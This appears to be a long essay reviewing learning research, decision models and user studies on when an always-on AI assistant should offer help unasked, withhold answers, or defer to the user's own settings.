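Many researchers think withholding help is wrong for beginners. In 2006 Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark published a widely cited attack on teaching with minimal guidance. Their argument starts from working memory, which can hold only a few new items at once. A beginner has no stored method for a problem, so they search for one by trial and error. The search uses up the attention they need to notice what kind of problem it is and why the right steps work. They may reach the answer but remember little about how they got there.

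The alternative to withholding help is a worked example, which shows a complete solution step by step. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* cites a large body of studies in which worked examples helped people learn, especially beginners. If this is right, a full answer with its reasons is sometimes the best way to teach, and an assistant that insists on asking questions instead wastes a beginner's effort.

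The advantage can reverse as people gain experience. Slava Kalyuga, Sweller and colleagues showed this in 2001 with trade apprentices, who at first learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. With more training the difference disappeared, and then they learned more from solving problems. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Someone who already knows a method gains little from reading it again, and matching the explanation to what they know takes attention.

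The reversal doesn't always appear. *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma* compared worked examples, problems with tutoring, examples containing errors for students to fix, and problems with no help. Worked examples took the least time and mental effort, but no format suited beginners better than more knowledgeable students, or the reverse. If a method teaches as much in less time, that is still a good reason not to let people struggle.

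Sweller's and Kapur's sides disagree less than their disputes suggest. Sweller's side has mostly studied whether beginners should see a solution or search for one. Kapur's side eventually gives every student the solution and studies whether attempting the problem first makes it more useful. Someone could consistently believe that beginners learn little from searching but that ten minutes of it prepares them for the explanation. The two sides do disagree about whether the problem or the explanation should come first. The answer may depend on the complexity of the material, since Ashman and colleagues (2020) suggest that the benefit of starting with a problem shrinks as students have to keep more things in mind.

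### When struggle is likely to help

Learners seem to benefit from struggle only when they know enough to make a sensible attempt, the solution is within reach of what they know, and an explanation follows. The physics students had already studied the relevant chapters, so the tutoring was partly revision. Kapur's students couldn't find the standard formula, but they knew enough arithmetic to invent measures that partly worked, and a teacher explained the rest.

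Suppose the programmer has written dozens of loops and has forgotten where `range` stops. She can print the months, see that the list ends at 11, and work out the rule. Six more minutes of silence might help her learn. But if this is her second day of programming and she isn't sure what a loop does, she doesn't know enough to work it out. She may change numbers at random until December appears, and if the assistant stays silent, whether she learns anything will depend on luck.

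The explanation matters even when she succeeds. If she changes 12 to 13 because 12 didn't work, the test passes, but she may still believe that `range` normally includes its upper limit. If the assistant then told her in one sentence that it never does, she would have a rule that she could also apply to the days of January. This wouldn't hinder her learning, since she no longer has a bug to find. It would still interrupt her, though, and she may have moved on.

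Whether to withhold help also depends on what there is to discover. `range` leaves out its upper limit by convention, which she can observe but could not have deduced. If she had never met the convention, being told it would help her more than thinking about the loop for an hour. Checking which values a loop produces, however, is a habit she will use in every programming language. An assistant could therefore reasonably tell her the convention and leave the checking to her, or ask which months the loop visits and explain the convention once she has looked.

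### Putting lost learning into the threshold

Horvitz's rule can take account of all this if help has one more cost. With the programmer's original numbers, B = 0.6 and C = 0.2, the threshold was 0.25. Let L be the learning she loses by getting help now, on the same scale. More exactly, L is the value of what she would have learned by carrying on, minus the value of what she learns from the help. Wanted help is then worth B − L, and speaking and silence balance when

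p(B − L) = (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p = C/(C + B − L).

The table shows how the threshold changes. The values of L are invented, like those of B and C.

| Learning lost, L | Threshold probability |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 |

When L is 0.5, the assistant should speak only if it is at least two-thirds sure that she wants help. Once L reaches B, silence is at least as good as speaking, however sure the assistant is, because the help she wants would do her at least as much harm as good.

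The first row covers a beginner who learns more from a worked example than from searching for a solution. L is negative for her, so help has a benefit beyond finishing the task, and the assistant should speak more readily than it would under Horvitz's original numbers. Kapur and Sweller could both accept this formula, but they would disagree about the sign of L for a given student at a given moment.

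The formula puts the loss from an unwanted answer at only C, on the assumption that the programmer can ignore it. But she can't unread an answer such as "Change 12 to 13". If she loses the learning whether or not she wanted the answer, speaking gains B − L with probability p and loses C + L otherwise. The threshold is then (C + L)/(B + C), or 0.875 when L is 0.5. This is a reason to put answers behind a click, so that she can choose not to read them.

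L also depends on how much the assistant reveals. Suppose the hint "Check where `range` stops" has a benefit of 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the full answer, because she still has to look up the rule, but reduces her learning by only 0.1. Its threshold is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1), or 0.33. If the assistant puts the probability that she wants help at 0.4, it should give the hint, although the full answer would be worse than silence. So when the full answer has a large L, the assistant should often say less rather than stay silent.

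Accounting for lost learning also raises the value of waiting. If she is making progress, she is learning while the assistant waits, so the wait can be worthwhile even if it gives no further evidence about whether she needs help. This does not justify silence when she is about to overwrite the only copy of the invoices, because B is then much larger than any plausible L.

L is hard to measure because it can't be observed on the user's screen. Measuring it requires a transfer test, in which the user attempts a new problem that needs the same skill, without help and preferably some time later. Researchers can give such a test to a class of physics students, but a company whose assistant watches people at work would have to withhold help from some of them at random and then wait until they encountered a similar problem.

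L is close to zero when the user already has the skill or, as with claiming refunds, doesn't want to learn it. A deadline raises B but doesn't reduce what the programmer would have learned.

*From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (Feng, Tian and Zhao, 2026) is a study of Chinese pupils preparing for the senior high school entrance exam. The pupils disliked tutoring programs that made them answer a series of questions before showing a solution. One eighth-grader with a lot of homework wanted quick answers to problems she already knew how to do, so that she could check her work. Making her struggle with those problems would have taught her very little. But the pupils and a teacher also described cases in which someone could follow a solution but couldn't then solve a slightly different problem, so a pupil in a hurry may still have something to learn.

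The same missing December could therefore have an L of 0.5 for someone learning Python and 0 for an accountant who borrowed the script and will never open it again. The assistant can't see this difference on the screen, but the accountant could explain it in one sentence.

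## The view that the user should decide

An assistant could learn something from the accountant's one sentence that it could not learn from hours of watching the screen. Some designers therefore want the user to decide. The assistant either waits for a request or follows a level of initiative the user has set.

### The debate of 1997

The computer scientists Ben Shneiderman (University of Maryland) and Pattie Maes (MIT Media Laboratory) debated this at two conferences in 1997, and the magazine *interactions* printed excerpts as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997). Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the result at once and can undo it. Maes defended software agents, which are programs that learn a person's habits and take the initiative.

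Shneiderman cared most about responsibility. He argued that people can take responsibility for the result when they can see what a program is doing and predict how it will respond. He showed FilmFinder, a program that displays about 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity. The user moves sliders to remove films that are too long or too old, and titles appear once fewer than 25 are left. It does not predict which films the user would like. Shneiderman also thought people want to feel they did the job themselves. The press release for CHI 97 (1997), the second of the conferences, summed up his side's view of what most people want as "control and a sense of accomplishment".

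Maes's agents were forerunners of today's always-on assistants. One, Letizia, watched a person browse the web, picked out keywords from the pages they visited, and followed links ahead of them to find other pages they might like. Maes argued that people had too much to keep track of and would have to delegate. She said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it. She partly accepted the complaint that agents "make the user dumb", since she would never learn about cars, but she wanted to learn about other things instead.

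Her reply works because she was talking about her own car. The value of the learning she loses by getting help, L, is close to zero, and she is the person who knows that. A trainee mechanic working on the same engine could not give the same answer.

By the end of the debate, Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than its title suggests. Maes said that users must be able to bypass an agent and must never feel out of control. Shneiderman accepted software that adapts beneath the surface, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature, as long as the part the user sees stays predictable. Maes thought they had mostly been looking at different problems, because Shneiderman's users were professionals with orderly data and hers were untrained people using the web. The debate could not show whose users did better, and in his closing remarks Shneiderman called for studies of real people doing real tasks.

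### A wish that doesn't show on the screen

One argument for letting the user decide is that users know better than the assistant whether they want help. The same adult may want to finish quickly today and work something out alone tomorrow. A programmer and an accountant may want different things from the assistant, but if both run a failing test three times and then stop typing, even a better model of behaviour wouldn't tell them apart.

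The view also rests on the user's authority over her own time. Even if the assistant could tell that six more minutes of struggle would teach the programmer something, she might prefer to spend them on lunch, and that wouldn't be a mistake. To overrule her, someone else would have to weigh learning Python against everything else she could do with the time.

People's wishes also differ in more ways than a single slider could capture. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts preferences about unprompted help into five categories, including when it may arrive and how much control the user keeps. One person might want to hear about deliveries only after six on weekdays, and another might want the assistant to ask before it spends more than $50. Xuan and colleagues trained an assistant on the preferences of 1,000 simulated people, then let it adapt to each real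 user from simple feedback. Participants in a 34-person study reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted.

An assistant that only responds to requests doesn't have to decide when to step in, but it fails people who need help and don't ask for it. Asking people what they want also has a problem, because their satisfaction and comfort with an assistant can be a poor guide to what they learn from its help.

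### Learning more and feeling worse about it

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard. The researchers randomly split each course into two groups for two classes, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. In the first class, one group heard a polished lecture in which the instructor solved the example problems. The other group tried the same problems in small teams while the instructor walked around asking questions, and then saw the same solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class. In each class, both groups got the same slides and handouts.

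Everyone got the answer, but only some groups had tried to find it first. An always-on assistant faces a similar choice about whether to let the user try before it answers.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on a twelve-question test after the active class, but their ratings of how much they had learned were 0.56 standard deviations lower. They were also keener to have all their physics courses taught as lectures. In interviews with 17 of them, 15 called the active class disjointed, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. (The test came at the end of each class, so the study doesn't show how long the advantage lasted.)

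Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistook the smoothness of the lecture for learning and the effort of the active class for failure. They cite an experiment by Shana Carpenter and colleagues (2013), in which students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. Students who saw the fluent lecturer expected to remember more but remembered the same amount. Rereading a passage made Roediger and Karpicke's students overconfident in a similar way. In Deslauriers's Harvard study, students who already knew more physics judged their learning better. If that holds elsewhere, an assistant should trust beginners least to judge their own learning.

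Surveys of ordinary courses have found similar results. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 77 per cent of students in classes with little group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5 per cent in classes with a lot of it.

But students don't always feel that they learn more from a lecture. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, ran a similar experiment with 146 second-year medical students. These students also learned more from the active session, and they seemed to notice that they had.

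| Active class compared with lecture, in standard deviations | Test score | Feeling of having learned |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard physics students | +0.46 | −0.56 |
| Medical students | +0.27 | +0.56 |
| Medical students in the top half of their year | +0.05 | +0.48 |

The last row makes these ratings hard to trust. Students in the top half of the year felt they had learned far more from the active session, yet their scores hardly differed between the two sessions. So the medical students' feelings were unreliable too, but in the opposite direction from the Harvard students'. They may have enjoyed the active session because it was less demanding than the Harvard one. Each discussion lasted only a minute or two, and they had already taken team-based classes in their first year.

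The programmer finds "Change 12 to 13" as easy to follow as a good lecture. She reads it, sees why it works and feels that she has learned something. If she then sets the assistant to give her full answers, she may be mistaking the least instructive option for the most instructive one.

### How often overruling the user would pay

This doesn't mean the assistant should ignore her setting. Suppose she and the accountant have both chosen "tell me the answer when you think I want it", and the assistant estimates that each has a 0.4 probability of wanting help. With the earlier numbers, speaking to the accountant is better than silence by 0.12. The programmer has an L of 0.5, so wanted help is worth only 0.1 to her, and speaking is worse than silence by 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08.

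An assistant that ignores the setting and stays silent gains 0.08 for each learner like her and loses 0.12 for each person like the accountant. It does more good than harm only if learners make up more than 60 per cent of the people who chose that setting. This calculation also omits the harm to people who discover that their settings do nothing. Asking users one question about their goals would separate the two groups without overruling anyone.

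### Deciding in advance

People usually know whether they want to learn Python, even though they may misjudge whether a full answer teaches it to them. The assistant can therefore ask about their goal and advise them on how to reach it. When the programmer opens her editor, it might ask whether she wants to learn from this task or just finish it. If she wants to learn, it can explain that answers tend to feel more instructive than they are, and suggest a rule such as "hints only".

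It matters when the user chooses how much help to get. Before a programmer runs into a bug, she can think about what she wants from the afternoon, but after six frustrating minutes, almost anyone would take the answer. She can guard against this by agreeing to "hints only" in advance, much as people leave their phone in another room before starting work.

An early choice doesn't help someone who believes that answers teach as much as hints, so the explanation has to come with the choice. There is some evidence that explanations work. At the start of another physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes telling students about active learning and how misleading a feeling of fluency can be. By the end of the semester, over 65 per cent said their view of active learning had significantly improved, and 75 per cent said the presentation had helped. These are the students' own reports, though,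 and some of them would probably have changed their minds over the semester without the presentation.

The programmer also needs a way to override her "hints only" setting immediately, because her manager may move the deadline to noon. A "show me" button could reveal the answer to the current bug and leave the setting in place for the next one. Another button could silence the assistant for an hour when even a hint is too much.

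If the override takes one click, some people will click it every time, and the rule will do nothing for them. A delay or a request for a reason would make the commitment stronger, but it would also get in the way when someone has a good reason to hurry. A designer might instead keep the override to one click and show people how often they use it. This seems right, because someone who learns that she revealed 14 of the last 15 answers can decide whether she still wants the rule.

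Users also have to understand what a setting does. During the debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. A colleague was photographing the event with that camera, and most of his pictures were blurred because he didn't know that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. A "Hints only" setting could fail in the same way. The programmer may not expect it to allow a hint such as "`range` leaves out its upper limit", which leaves her only one keystroke to do. She would learn more from a few examples beside the setting than from its name.

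### Paternalism and its exceptions

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice for their own good. If the programmer asks for the answer and the assistant keeps replying "Which months does this loop visit?", it is being paternalistic, however much she learns. But if she chose "hints only" and hasn't used the override, the assistant is following her decision when it asks the same question. Pretending not to know the answer would be worse than refusing to give it, because she wouldn't know she could insist.

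Silence is harder to classify when the user has neither asked for help nor chosen a setting. It doesn't override any choice she made, but the developer has chosen for her by setting the default, whether that default is eager or quiet. A default of giving hints seems a modest imposition on people who say they are learning, if it is openly described and easy to change.

Children have a weaker claim to decide for themselves, since they are worse at foreseeing what they will later need, and parents and teachers already make many such choices for them. But their wishes are still informative. The eighth-grader in Feng and colleagues' study who wanted quick answers to problems he could already solve had a reasonable case. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the rules for younger users that it clarified in August 2026 concern appropriate relationships between models and teenagers,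 which is a separate matter from how much of their homework a model should do.

A student taking a course has accepted the teacher's rules, and other people use the grade to judge what the student can do alone. So an adult student's wish for the answer doesn't settle the matter, though it would at home. The teacher can reasonably turn off the option to override the assistant's silence during an assignment, as long as students know about it.

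In safety-critical work, other people bear the consequences, so the user can't waive a warning on their behalf. The programmer's "hints only" rule shouldn't suppress a warning that she is about to overwrite the only copy of the company's invoices. But speaking up more often isn't always safer. Asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman replied that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, and that in an emergency people can do only what they have rehearsed. That suggests the organization should set the rules for interrupting in advance and train people with them, rather than leave the pilot or the software to improvise in flight. Maes said she worked on tasks where an error does little harm, because she expected it to be very hard to build agents that are always right.

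### What developers have published

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, from January 2026, describes acceptable reliance on the model as reliance the person would endorse on reflection. One person who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, while another may. Anthropic also doesn't want the model to optimize for engagement or reliance.

This test fits the programmer's case well. She might be grateful for "Change 12 to 13" today and regret it next month, when she makes the same mistake and her loop over January stops at the 30th. But unless she has said what she wants, the model has to guess what she would endorse, and asking her was supposed to avoid that guess.

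On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, including human agency, as described in its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". The earlier *Model Spec* (2025) already ruled out using OpenAI's models to undermine human autonomy. The new version adds defaults for supporting agency and a section on using conversations and memories to work out what people intend. A dot could then learn from last week's chat that the programmer is taking a Python course, without asking her again.

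In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions line by line and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. A stuck user who hasn't asked for help is a difficult case, because supporting her ability to act for herself could equally mean leaving her alone or telling her the rule about `range` so that she can get on with her project.

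General values, such as supporting human agency, also don't determine how many texts a dot may send in a day. Two developers could both sincerely hold that value and still choose very different thresholds for speaking.

### Who gains when the assistant speaks

A company has reasons to prefer the lower threshold. A subscriber whose assistant stays quiet all week may wonder what they are paying for, and a message reminds them that it is there. Siegler argued that an assistant that makes the first move also gets people past the empty chat box. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* refers to a commitment to optimize responses for the user's benefit rather than revenue. That commitment matters, but outsiders cannot easily check it while the company can measure whether users accept help more easily than whether they learn.

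Commercial pressure also pushes in the other direction. Xuan and colleagues note that people who repeatedly get badly timed help start to ignore it or turn it off. A company that wants to keep its users therefore has good reason to avoid annoying them, but much less reason to avoid well-timed, polite answers that leave them no better at the task, because users will accept those answers and come back for more. Training a model on users' reactions could make it more likely to give such answers.

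User settings protect people only if people can find them. A company could offer a "hints only" setting and still leave most users with full answers by making full answers the default.

### What the assistant has to see

People who let an assistant observe them continuously give up some privacy before they know whether they will get anything for it. Maes's laboratory had built an agent called Yenta that read a person's email and files, extracted keywords and compared them with those from other people's agents to introduce users with the same rare interests. An always-on assistant can see much more. The one watching the programmer can see the company's invoices, and it could record how often she gets stuck and on what, which her employer might want to see.

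Some of this exposure is avoidable. Xuan and colleagues built an assistant that adapts to its user on the device, without sending the feedback to a remote server. They trained it on simulated people, partly to avoid needing real users' logs. Stating a goal also reduces the need for surveillance, because an assistant that has been told "I'm learning Python" has to guess much less from keystrokes.

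The wearer of smart glasses can decide when the assistant may speak, but no user setting can solve the problem that the glasses also film other people, who had no say in the settings. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) treats privacy and social acceptability as limits on the everyday use of such glasses. It cites market figures showing that shipments of glasses without displays more than doubled in 2025.

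An assistant that observes nothing until someone calls it avoids most of these problems, but it can't warn the programmer before she overwrites the invoices.

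## The view that help should be offered before it is asked for, and the trials that test it

A programmer can't ask for a warning about a file she doesn't know she is about to overwrite. People who want assistants to take the initiative argue that a lot of ordinary help is like this, because someone may not notice a mistake, or may notice it but not know what to ask for. An assistant that waits for a request mainly helps people who are good at asking, who may need help least.

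The missing December is partly an exception, because the programmer knows from a failed test that something is wrong. Without the test, the program would have run, the report would have looked normal, and she might have sent it to her manager with only eleven months in it. She would have given no sign of needing help, however long the assistant waited.

### People who don't ask, and people who click for the answer

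Tutoring programs record every answer and hint request, so researchers can check whether students ask for help when they are stuck. Aleven and Koedinger (2000), in *Limitations of Student Control*, found that students often failed to ask for a hint even after several errors. Ido Roll, who later studied such records with them, told Education Week (2011) that after one error, 25 per cent of 10th- and 11th-grade maths students asked for help and 75 per cent tried again. The pattern was the same after any number of errors in a row. Trying again after one error is sensible and may be productive struggle. But if students are no more likely to ask after the fourth error than after the first, they aren't treating repeated errors as a sign that they need help.

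Other students ask for help in a way that lets them avoid thinking. In many of these programs, each click on the hint button brings a more specific hint, and the last one gives the answer. Roll, Aleven and McLaren, in *The Help Tutor*, cite a 2006 analysis in which 30 per cent of students' actions were requests for another hint before they had time to read the previous one. This behaviour, called hint abuse, is one form of gaming the system, or exploiting how a program works to get through it without learning.

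Such habits are widespread. Razzaq and Heffernan (2010), in *Hints*, cite a 2004 study by Aleven and colleagues in which unproductive help-seeking made up 72 per cent of observed student actions. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, cite another study in which 94 per cent of students gamed the system, though not necessarily most of the time. Their own analysis of 500 conversations suggests that students have carried the habit over to language models. Teachers had set up most of the tools for guided dialogue, but students mainly used them to get answers. Where the tools were optional, use clustered around deadlines, and one exam week accounted for 59 per cent of a semester's interactions.

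A student who clicks through hints to the answer may be trying to learn rather than avoid work. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines (2008) point out that the last hint may be the easiest way for her to get a worked example she needs, and that she may learn from it if she then explains the answer to herself.

Offering help first could benefit students who avoid asking, but it wouldn't stop anyone from clicking through to the answer. To prevent that, the assistant would have to limit how much it reveals. Students can also be taught to ask for help better. A program called the Help Tutor commented on students' use of hints while they worked, and Aleven, Roll and colleagues (2016) report in *Help Helps, but only so Much* that this led students to use help more deliberately.

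### A hint after every mistake

Razzaq and Heffernan compared the two policies in a maths program that eighth-graders at a suburban American school already used. One policy showed students a hint only when they clicked for it, and the other showed one whenever they gave a wrong answer. Each student worked on two algebra topics, one under each policy, and took the same four-question test before and after each topic.

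The 61 students who finished both topics improved by 14 percentage points when they had to ask for hints and by 4 points when hints came automatically. On a four-question test, the difference is about four-tenths of a question. The estimated effect was 0.35 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.74, so the true difference could be negligible or large.

One possible reason is that the automatic hints arrived before students could look for their own mistakes. Razzaq and Heffernan quote a 1982 warning from Burton and Brown that a coach who tells a student something "is robbing him of the opportunity to discover it for himself". The program also gave a hint after every error, whether the student had misunderstood the topic or just made a slip. A system that estimates who needs help, such as the later HelpNeed predictor, might have timed its hints better. In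 an earlier experiment that Razzaq and Heffernan cite, Murray and VanLehn (2006) found that unasked help worked better for some students and could save time when they were floundering.

Students who rarely clicked for hints did about equally well whether hints came automatically or only on request, though they should have gained most from automatic hints if help avoidance were the main problem. Students who asked for many hints learned more when they controlled the timing. This comparison is weak because each group had only about 30 students and the researchers sorted them by their behaviour under one of the two policies. But students who were weaker at maths asked for about twice as many hints as stronger ones (11 against 5.4), so in this class the students who needed more help did tend to ask for it.

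Hints on demand may have had an advantage because the students had used them all year, while the automatic hints were new and perhaps confusing. The experiment took one class period.

### More conversation, but no clear gain in learning

An assistant can also start a conversation itself. Otmani, Bodonhelyi and colleagues (2026), in *Should AI Ask First?*, had 81 people watch a 14-minute video about Bayes' theorem with an AI mentor available. The mentor only answered questions for one group, while for the other it also sent short prompts at natural breaks, such as the start of a new chapter. According to a summary by the Technical University of Munich (2026), the mentor adapted these prompts to the person's score on an initial test and didn't send one if it had just exchanged messages with them.

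The prompts did reach people who would otherwise have ignored the mentor. When it waited, 32 per cent of people never used it, compared with 8 per cent when it spoke first. People exchanged an average of 10.5 messages with the mentor that spoke first and 2.9 with the one that waited. Some of that increase was almost automatic, since a mentor that asks questions will get replies, but the conversations also covered more topics and strayed less often from the subject.

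Yet the extra conversation didn't measurably increase how much people learned. Both groups improved, and the people whose mentor had waited improved more, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also felt they had more choice and control. Makers who judged an always-on assistant by how much people talked to it would choose the mentor that spoke first, without any evidence that it taught more.

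A much longer study with human tutors leaned towards the opposite conclusion. In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 635 middle-school pupils practised maths with an adaptive program while tutors were available by video. In the spring, tutors checked in on pupils whose earlier test scores were below the median for their grade, while the others had to ask for help. Gurung and colleagues looked for a jump in progress at the median, where pupils had almost the same scores but tutors treated them differently.

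They found no significant difference there. Further below the median, pupils seemed to benefit more from tutors who took the initiative, but the average advantage just missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). Pupils whose tutors took the initiative also each got about seven and a half minutes of a tutor's time per session, compared with one to three minutes for those who had to ask. Even a clear advantage could therefore have come from the extra tutoring rather than from who initiated it.

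### A tutor that mostly speaks up about mistakes

*Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (Kotalwar, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing an always-on assistant. In the study, 117 American adults who had studied calculus worked on problems with pen and paper for 35 minutes under a phone camera. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three AI tutors. The first could only chat, the second could also see the page when someone asked a question, and the third kept watching between questions and could speak first. Comparing the second and third tutors separates the effect of taking the initiative from the effect of seeing the work.

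At regular intervals, the third version checked the latest image of the page, earlier images, and the help it had already given, then chose one of three actions.

| What the tutor finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A clear error that matters, even if it has seen it only once | Identifies the error, explains why it matters and gives one hint, but not the correction |
| A valid approach stuck at the same step for a set time | Supports the next step |
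| Anything else, including a pause with no other sign of trouble | Waits |

The tutor also left a quiet period after every message. It checked people's pages 5,047 times and chose to wait 96 per cent of the time. It delivered 167 unprompted messages, about four per person, with 157 about errors and ten about stalled work. Eight of the 40 people with this version received none. PRISM, by contrast, seems to have spoken at nearly every test event.

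This policy limited how often the tutor spoke and how much it revealed, but not how soon it spoke. With the programmer's code, the tutor might have told her in the first minute that her loop misses a month and that she should check its upper limit. She would still have had to look up the rule, but not find the faulty line. Someone who values impasses would want a delay between spotting an error and mentioning it, and this trial didn't test one.

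Before and after the session, people took nine-question tests without help.

| Tutor | Before | After | After, adjusted for starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 2.98 | 4.40 | 4.68 |
| Chat and camera | 3.70 | 4.49 | 4.22 |
| Chat, camera and initiative | 3.38 | 4.90 | 4.88 |

All three groups improved, and their adjusted scores did not differ significantly. Everyone had practised for 35 minutes and could see worked solutions, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the tutors.

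Among people who scored one out of nine on the first test, Kotalwar and colleagues estimate that those whose tutor took the initiative finished 1.08 points ahead of those whose tutor watched but waited. Among people who scored six, the estimated advantage was 0.20 points. This would make sense if beginners miss more of their own mistakes. However, the confidence interval for the beginners runs from −0.18 to 2.35, and the researchers decided to look at prior knowledge only after seeing the scores. They call the advantage a hypothesis and estimate that testing it properly would take about 330 people.

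People liked the unprompted help. The 32 who received it mostly disagreed that it had interrupted their work (an average of 2.45 on a scale from 1 to 7) and agreed that it had supported their progress (5.53). Eleven of them wanted more of it. Eight people whose tutors never spoke first wished the tutors would. One of them said she wouldn't know how to phrase a question that would get a useful answer.

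But one participant who wanted the tutor to point out mistakes without being asked did not want it to suggest the next step. Secondary-school students surveyed in Li and Eguchi's *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) similarly preferred to start with small hints and get more support gradually.

People seem to react worse to unrequested help when they only imagine it. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) used short written scenes in two experiments with 761 and 571 people. In some scenes, the message "Hey, let me help you with this" pops up from ChatGPT while the reader is working. In others, the reader asks for the same help. Readers found the uninvited help more threatening and were less willing to accept it. The calculus tutor may have avoided this reaction because it pointed to a particular error, whereas the pop-up implied that the reader needed help before anything had gone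 wrong.

### Programmers who got more done, and programmers who wanted to think

*Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested unprompted suggestions with 65 students who could already program. Each student spent 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three versions that also made suggestions. Suggestions appeared as one-line summaries that the student could expand. Two of these versions offered them after five seconds of inactivity, at most once every 20 seconds, and as soon as the student ran code that failed. One of the two could also preview a change in the student's code. The third and most eager version waited only five seconds between rounds and showed five suggestions at a time instead of three.

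| Version | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Share who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview | 12% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 12% | 47% |

All three versions helped students get more done, but fewer than half of the students who used the most eager version preferred it to ordinary chat, and several called it distracting or annoying. An assistant can therefore improve people's work and still lead them to turn it off. Students with the eager version opened more suggestions than those with the standard version but copied fewer into their code, though neither difference was statistically significant. The eager version also lacked some of the instructions that guided what it suggested, so the frequency of suggestions may not be the only reason students disliked it.

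A bigger problem with the productivity gain is that the ordinary chat assistant couldn't see the student's code, while the versions that made suggestions could. One student called the ordinary assistant "pretty useless" because it had no information about what she was working on. Chen and colleagues' trial therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from offering help unasked. A fairer comparison would include an assistant that could read the code but waited for a question, like the second version of the calculus tutor.

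Some of the students' comments do support offering help unasked. They said they received suggestions about things they hadn't considered and didn't know to ask for. Suggestions about errors that hadn't yet caused a visible failure were also among the kinds they accepted most often. The report with eleven months would contain such an error.

In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) built Codellaborator, an assistant that could send messages and edit code without being asked. Eighteen computer science students each did three short projects with three versions of it. One version responded only to requests, a second also took the initiative, and a third did so while using a moving cursor to show what it was doing. The projects took about 17 minutes on average, with no significant difference between the versions.

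Students understood the assistant's responses faster when it took the initiative, in about 19 seconds instead of 35. Pu and colleagues suggest this was because the help arrived when it was relevant. But students also found the versions that took the initiative more disruptive. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated disruption at 1.56 for the version that waited, 4.61 for the one that took the initiative without a visible cursor and 3.78 for the one with a cursor. The cursor seemed to reduce disruption, but the difference between the last two ratings was not statistically significant.

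Pu and colleagues also recorded what happened after each of 398 unprompted interventions. Students used 53 per cent and ignored or missed 35 per cent. The other 12 per cent distracted them from their work without helping. Interventions worked best right after the student did something, such as running the program or pasting in a block of code.

Inactivity was a poor signal that students needed help. Codellaborator offered help after 30 seconds without activity, on the assumption that someone who had stopped typing was under little mental strain and might be stuck. Students said they were usually thinking hard at those moments and preferred to try solving the problem themselves before asking for help. The programmer hasn't typed anything for forty seconds, so Codellaborator would have interrupted her ten seconds ago. The calculus tutor would have responded to the error in her loop rather than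 to her pause.

Students also disagreed about when they wanted help. Three welcomed comments from the assistant after their program failed, while two opposed them because they feared the comments would make debugging harder. Half of the 18 came to rely on the assistant to write code while they reviewed it. Some worried that they no longer understood the code, and one said it felt less like his own the more the assistant took the initiative. Neither programming study tested what students could do afterwards without help, so the productivity gain is evidence about performance rather than learning.

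### Differences that these trials could have missed

The randomized trials were small and short, and none of them included a delayed test.

| Trial | People | Time with the assistant | Test without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razzaq and Heffernan | 61 | One class period | Same day |
| Otmani and colleagues | 81 | A 14-minute video | Same day |
| Kotalwar and colleagues | 117 | 35 minutes | Same day |
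| Chen and colleagues | 65 | 40 minutes, half with suggestions | None |
| Pu and colleagues | 18 | Three tasks of up to 30 minutes | None |

The lack of delayed tests matters because which of two methods works better can depend on when people are tested, as it did when Roediger and Karpicke compared rereading with recall. An unprompted hint might raise scores on the same day but not help the programmer with the loop over January next month. A short trial also can't show whether people get used to an assistant that speaks first or grow tired of it.

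A trial can find no significant difference and still leave open whether an assistant should speak or wait. In the calculus study, people whose tutor took the initiative finished 0.66 points ahead of those whose tutor watched and waited. The uncertainty was about 0.9 points either way, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.6. The top of that range is more than the 1.26 points that the average participant gained in the whole session. The results are therefore consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or a slight harm from taking the initiative.

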